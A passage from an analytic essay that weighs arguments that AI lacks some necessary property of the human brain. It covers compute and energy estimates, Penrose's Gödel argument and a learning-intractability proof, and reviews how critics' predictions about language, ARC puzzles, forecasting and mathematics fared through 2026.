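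The seven-layer network has 9.2 million weights, and using each of them once a millisecond takes about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. For the whole cortex that comes to 3 × 10^20 operations per second, or 300,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Thirty years at that rate would take 3 × 10^29 operations, about 600 times as many as Grok 4's training. If the computation available to developers kept growing fourfold each year, it would increase 600-fold in less than five years, so even the largest figure would move the brain-and-lifetime milestone only to about 2030.

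There are good reasons to doubt that the largest figure is a requirement. How hard a thing is to predict does not show how much useful work it does. Predicting exactly how a flag will flap might also take a deep network, but that would not make the flag a powerful computer. The ELSC summary leaves it to future research to determine which of the cell's abilities the brain uses.

Some neuron-level details are probably useful. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which certain dendrites could tell whether exactly one of two inputs was active. A single artificial unit cannot do this, but two layers of units can do it easily. Similarly, the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues shows that enough ordinary artificial units can reproduce the behaviour of a complicated cell. A sceptic can use this result to argue that AI will cost more than people think, but not that AI needs a new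 kind of unit.

### The brain's 20 watts

The brain's 20-watt power use is better treated as a question of cost, although people often cite it as proof that computers work in the wrong way.

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy a brain uses in thirty years would cost about $530. Nvidia's H100 chips perform very roughly 3 × 10^11 useful operations per joule in a large cluster. At that efficiency, training Grok 4 took about 460 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 90,000 times as much as the brain's thirty-year total. The electricity would have cost about $46 million. A company can afford that, since it pays for the training only once.

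Running the model afterwards costs even less. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as 500 brains, and uses about a dollar of electricity an hour. Even if an AI system needed a whole server to do one person's job, its electricity would cost far less than wages in a rich country, though the chips cost more than the electricity.

Energy becomes an obstacle when people want very many such workers. A billion of these servers would draw 10 trillion watts, about three times the world's average electricity generation. One server can handle many users at once, which greatly reduces the total, and newer chips do more work per joule. But power stations and transmission lines take years to build. A sceptic can reasonably argue that a shortage of electricity will slow the spread of AI through the economy, though that argument does not depend on the brain.

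### Arguments that no computer could do it

The sceptics discussed so far describe a property that engineers might eventually supply. A few others argue that no computer can ever have the property they describe. If they are right, AI will always lack X, so the second condition always holds, and the forecast for any date can be at most one minus the probability that transformative AI needs X. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that human thought contains a process that computers cannot carry out, and a 20% chance that transformative work would need that process if it exists. This should lower their probability of transformative AI by at most about six percentage points.

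Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, argues that the brain is not literally a computer because nobody can program it. A computer's user chooses a program for the machine to run. In a brain, the strengths of the connections change by the same natural processes as everything else, and nobody sets them to achieve a goal. Brette may well be right, but that would not be enough to show that transformative AI is far off, because a computer could still do the same work as a brain.

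The physicist Roger Penrose made the most famous argument of this kind in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of mathematical rules that a computer could follow and that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove.

Penrose argues that if such a set of rules, F, captured everything that human mathematicians can establish, they could see that F is reliable, since it describes their own reasoning. They could therefore see that F's Gödel statement is true. But F cannot prove that statement, so F would not capture everything they can establish. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not a computation. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes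 inside cells.

The argument depends on the premise that mathematicians could know that F is consistent. They might not be able to, because the rules behind human reasoning could be far too complicated for anyone to check, and might not be consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the logical system on which Gottlob Frege had built arithmetic, although its axioms had seemed sound to Frege. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Gödel's theorem, which still allows that people are machines. He concluded that if a person is a machine of this kind, the person cannot know which one.

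Max Tegmark challenged the physical proposal in 2000, calculating that its quantum states would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, whereas nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his collaborators answered that the states could last up to about a ten-thousandth of a second.

Even if Penrose were right about the mind, transformative AI would hardly need the ability he describes. Mathematicians can derive nearly all known mathematics from one standard set of axioms, and a computer can search for proofs from those axioms. Designing a drug or running a company does not require anyone to see the truth of a Gödel statement. Penrose's argument would also rule out only thinking computers, and he allowed that people might one day build a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

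In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that computers cannot have human intelligence because they can only run mathematical models. Human intelligence, in their view, is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which together form a complex system, like the weather or an economy. They say nobody can write equations that predict such a system well enough, because it constantly takes in energy, changes its own structure and responds differently in different circumstances.

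One reply is that trained networks do not need anyone to write the equations. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a network learns from a sample of past behaviour, and a complex system keeps changing in ways that no sample represents. They describe a real weakness, and their argument resembles Reed's and Patel's reasons for doubting that AI can learn a job in advance.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument fails at its key premise, that a machine would have to model the human brain to match its abilities. The Wrights did not model a bird's nervous system, and an AI system that does a person's job does not have to predict what that person's brain would do. People also predict complex systems poorly, but they still manage companies and treat patients by making rough guesses and correcting their mistakes. A machine only has to do this about as well as they do. The book includes a chapter on why machines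 will not master human language. Language models may not have mastered it in the book's sense, but they use it well enough to do a great deal of paid work.

### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thought may be a computation. They argue instead that nobody can find the right program by learning from examples, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

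Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too fast with its size. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps for a problem of size n finishes in a fifth of a millisecond when n is 60. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 36 years for the same problem, and about 40 trillion years when n is 100.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, described by n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that acts in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

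probability of a human-like action ≥ (number of human-like actions ÷ number of possible actions) + ε

Here ε can be small, and she doesn't have to succeed every time, but neither ε nor her chance of success can shrink too fast as n grows.

Van Rooij and colleagues then use a puzzle that other research had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives examples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, the solver could run it on the examples and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and repeated failure would point to the second. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

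Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built within the next few decades are extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They expect such systems to look impressive in casual tests but fail in rigorous ones.

Guerzhoy (2024) identified the proof's weak point in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns scrambled by encryption, so the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every such pattern. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern. For instance, people playing chess make legal moves. The proof does not show that this particular pattern is hard to learn.

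Guerzhoy illustrates the proof's flaw by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" and leaving the rest unchanged. The altered proof would imply that no machine can learn to recognize the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, although networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones. Image networks succeed because their design suits the structure of natural images. A design suited to human behaviour might exist too, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it does.

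Children are another counterexample. A child also learns to act in human-like ways partly from examples of what people do, and does so in about twenty years. The child is born with a brain that suits the task, but in that case a suitable starting design makes the learning possible, and the theorem does not show that engineers cannot find one. People already cope with problems that are intractable in general. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes how choosing a rational action can take astronomical resources in some cases, which makes it puzzling that people manage to make everyday decisions. Presumably most of the situations they face are not the worst cases.

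The theorem also describes what happens as situations become ever more complicated, but does not establish the size at which learning becomes impractical. It is also about imitating people. Even a corrected proof would not show that AI cannot design a better turbine, because a good design need not be one that a human engineer would have produced.

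## How earlier claims of necessity have fared

Claims that a machine will never do some particular thing are about as old as the digital computer. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gave their general form as "you will never be able to make one to do X". Suggestions for X at the time included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

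### Turing's replies

People usually gave no reasons for these claims. Turing thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which did one job and were useless for a slightly different one. He blamed many of these limits on a lack of memory. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, so limits that seemed inherent in machines were partly due to how little they could store.

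Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do something it was said to be incapable of rarely impressed anyone. People thought the method was "rather base" because it had to be mechanical. Critics who reject a substitute because it works differently from the brain are making a similar complaint.

Turing discussed an early argument that machines lack a necessary property of the brain. It held that the nervous system is continuous, while a digital computer works in separate steps. In a continuous system, a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. Turing accepted the difference and compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that was also continuous. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could give the same sort of answer. If asked for the value of π, for example, it could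 choose at random among numbers from 3.12 to 3.16, favouring 3.14. Someone who saw only the answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

Today's machines use words properly and, at least in mathematics, do something really new. They learn from experience only partly, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. Nobody can tell whether a machine enjoys strawberries and cream, but AI can change the world without enjoying them.

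### Dreyfus on bodily know-how

Turing also considered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers every situation. A driver may know what to do at a red light and at a green one, but not when both come on together. He agreed that nobody could write a complete set of such rules, but argued that behaviour could still follow laws that nobody has found. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a new number.

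The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the point about rules into a much stronger argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that intelligence depends on know-how that people cannot put into words, which they get from having a body and needs. A good driver sees at once what matters in a situation, but a program that works from explicit facts needs a rule to tell it which facts matter, then another rule for when the first applies, and so on without end.

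Chess was one of Dreyfus's examples. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he described how human players "zero in" on a promising part of the board, which programs that counted out moves one by one could not do. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, which it did in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus said that he had never ruled out a champion program, but the skill he described turned out to be unnecessary for one. He was still a far better guide than Simon and Newell to how long it would take.

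Dreyfus mainly targeted AI built from hand-written rules, and researchers did largely abandon that approach to common sense. Neural networks escape the regress because they learn without anyone stating the rules. In his introduction to the 1992 edition, Dreyfus replied that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. That claim has fared worse, because language models have neither and can still hold a conversation on almost any subject, although they do not always generalize as people do.

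### Words, sums and tables

Recent claims are easier to judge when the critic named a task that machines would fail. There are roughly three possible outcomes: AI does the task using a substitute for the property, AI has acquired the property, or the property is still missing.

In January 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that neural networks needed too much data and could not learn a concept from a definition. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Two years later, GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly after reading a single definition. It did this through in-context learning, having first trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so training still used data inefficiently. Marcus had said only that deep learning could not learn from definitions at the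 time.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system trained only on text can learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. As an illustration, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI published GPT-3 that May, weeks before the conference where they presented the paper. Given some examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test.

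This shows that the sums were a poor test of understanding, though it does not settle whether GPT-3 understood numbers, which was their main concern. The assumption behind the test is much older than language models. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls the belief in 1983 that developers would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meaning into a machine. Language models start training with nothing like a dictionary, and they develop their own system for representing what words mean as they get better at predicting the next word.

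LeCun made the best-known prediction of this kind when arguing that machines need physical experience. On a podcast in January 2022, he described pushing a table with an object on it. The object moves with the table, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023, so he was wrong that a model could not learn this piece of common sense from text. Models still make mistakes about physical situations, and LeCun may yet be right that robots need a different kind of training.

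### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

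Chollet thought language models retrieve and recombine patterns they have seen, so they cannot adapt to really new problems. In June 2024, when he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving the puzzles, he argued that making the models larger would not change this. GPT-4o scored about 5% on them at the time.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on Chollet's test. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, so the improvement did not come from size alone. Models that skip this step still do badly on the puzzles, so Chollet was right about the method he was criticizing. But even if transformative AI requires the ability to adapt, his argument would still have depended on machines being slow to gain that ability, and researchers made most of the missing progress on his test within six months.

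Chollet and his colleagues then made harder versions of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, discover the goal and plan. People can solve all of them. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that the best models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

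In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto compared that model's score of 7.8% in July with the 0.43% its predecessor had scored about three months earlier. He noted that if the trend continued, models would solve the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 has 100% on the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the result depended on memory. Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected. It also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. So Astra learned these games from less experience of them than most people need, although it had already been trained on far more data than any person sees.

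Astra also turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the situation. Marcus had argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that AI would not build rich models of the world without substantial built-in knowledge and hybrid designs that combine neural networks with symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The result supports his view that symbolic models of the world are useful, but it is less clear whether developers have to build in the machinery for them, because Astra may have learned to write such rules during training. Marcus himself complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

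Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from the company Thinking Machines, solved 96.5% of the original puzzles but scored 2.55% on the games.

### Forecasting without lived experience

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he suspected they were the wrong tool. He changed his mind in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He still thinks their judgment is generally worse than ours, because they lack people's lived sense of how things tend to go. But he now thinks forecasters often use judgment only because a thorough analysis would take too long, and a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, an agent from a company he works with read Ethiopian election results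 in Amharic.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes another advantage AIs have over human forecasters, who can't forget an outcome and try again. Developers can wipe a system's memory, give it only the information available before a past event, and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast.

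Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

| Critic | Property said to be missing | Expected limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018 | Data efficiency | Learning a concept from a definition | Limit bypassed, property still missing |
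| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A link between words and the world | Simple sums | Limit gone, property disputed |
| Marcus, 2020 | Built-in symbols and knowledge | Rich models of the world | Acquired in simple games, perhaps without building it in |
| LeCun, 2022 | Physical experience | Knowing what happens to an object on a moving table | Bypassed |
| Chollet, 2024 | Adapting to new problems | ARC puzzles | Acquired for these tests by a new training method |
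| De Neufville, 2025 | Judgment from lived experience | Matching the best forecasters | Bypassed on ordinary questions |

### Doing something really new

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to *originate* anything", and people have said much the same about language models. Mathematics is a good place to test the claim, because an open problem has no published answer to copy and a computer can check a proof.

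In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he had given AI only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such a breakthrough in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

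In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. In the version they resolved, an outside force acts on the fluid. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credited Claude with the crucial steps and said he was not yet an expert in those parts.

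The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two other tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

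Yudkowsky argued that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than earlier results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

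This result makes it hard to argue that AI cannot produce new ideas in mathematics. Either Claude has some of the insight that critics thought AI lacked, or great mathematics needs less of it than they believed. The result does not refute Penrose, because the proof follows from ordinary axioms and his argument concerns truths that a given set of rules cannot prove. It also doesn't show how well AI can do original work that no computer can check.

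### Paid work and other limits

The Remote Labor Index covers work that is much harder to check. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

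That is about four doublings in 13 months. Many of the projects require judging how something looks or anticipating what a client will want, so the rise is evidence against the view that such work requires the brain's way of learning. But AI still falls short on nearly three projects in five. GPT-6 Astra, which solved almost all the ARC games, scored only about 21% on these projects.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that standard tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. The best-known chart, from METR, shows how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a person would need. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected the figure for 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without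 help. Naam attributes the gap to how the test tasks are selected, because a test that a computer can mark leaves out much of the mess of real work. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

People disagree about how serious other weaknesses are. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that AI's writing remained "remarkably bad" in late November. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Astra does his work faster but lacks a creative spark. In the same article, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person after reading far less. No current model comes close to that, but Bach is describing an ideal learner and does not name a task that today's models will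 fail without that ability.

### How forecasters have moved

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

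He gives two main reasons for his errors. First, in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. He now thinks that if AI is improving steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A sceptic who dismissed the first Remote Labor Index result because 2.5% is close to zero would have made the same mistake.

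Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates about four years later, to 2031 for an automated coder and 2034 for superintelligence (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). It moved them earlier in April 2026, and slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by then had been less than 4%. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not say with confidence why their model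 had been wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These changes are evidence about the pace of AI, which is relevant to the second condition. They are much weaker evidence about any particular property, because a forecaster can expect faster progress without a view on whether AI will acquire data efficiency or advance without it.

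### What a record of failed claims can show

A prediction that AI will never do something can be refuted but not confirmed, because AI could still do it later. Suppose 30 critics each make such a prediction, and AI refutes ten of them. The other 20 remain open, so every settled prediction is a failure, however good the critics' judgment was. Only predictions with deadlines can give a fair success rate, and few critics set deadlines.

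Marcus did so at the end of 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. In September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. The ARC games look a little like the video game task, so the result of the bet may depend on how strictly the judges interpret that task.

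People also remember the funniest failed predictions. LeCun's "GPT-5000" remark is easy to quote, while critics who correctly said that a product would disappoint get little credit. Listing only the sceptics' mistakes would make optimists look more reliable than they have been. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

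A machine may also pass a test without having the property the test was meant to detect. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, describes playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. The chatbot always goes first, so it loses every round, and then suggests that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. The example illustrates chatbots' general failure to see "outside the box they're in". A developer could train a chatbot to explain why it lost without making it any more aware of its circumstances elsewhere. According to an editor's note, newer image generators no longer have another problem discussed in the conversation, but the lack of context is a broader issue.

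Some claims are too vague ever to be judged right or wrong. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever says that AI has returned to an "age of research" after five years dominated by scaling. If AI reaches human level through both larger models and new training methods, those who said scaling was enough and those who said new methods were needed will all be able to say they were right, as happened with o3.

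De Neufville's forecasting case weakens the strong argument's first condition, that the property is necessary, because AI succeeded without it. Chollet's case weakens the second condition, that machines will take a long time to acquire the property, because AI acquired it sooner than predicted, though the property may still have been necessary. Each case is evidence only about the kind of work tested.

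A result should change someone's view of transformative AI more when the task closely resembles transformative work. Suppose a sceptic is 60% sure that transformative AI needs X. The sceptic thinks AI without X has an 80% chance of failing to run a small company if X is necessary, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If AI without X runs the company well, the 60% should fall to 30%. If the task is instead a puzzle game, and the chances of failure are 40% and 30%, success should lower the 60% only to about 56%.

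Most of the limits that AI has overcome so far concern short questions, games and problems with checkable answers. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment, but its projects typically take a professional only hours or days, and the client has already decided what to ask for. Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment.
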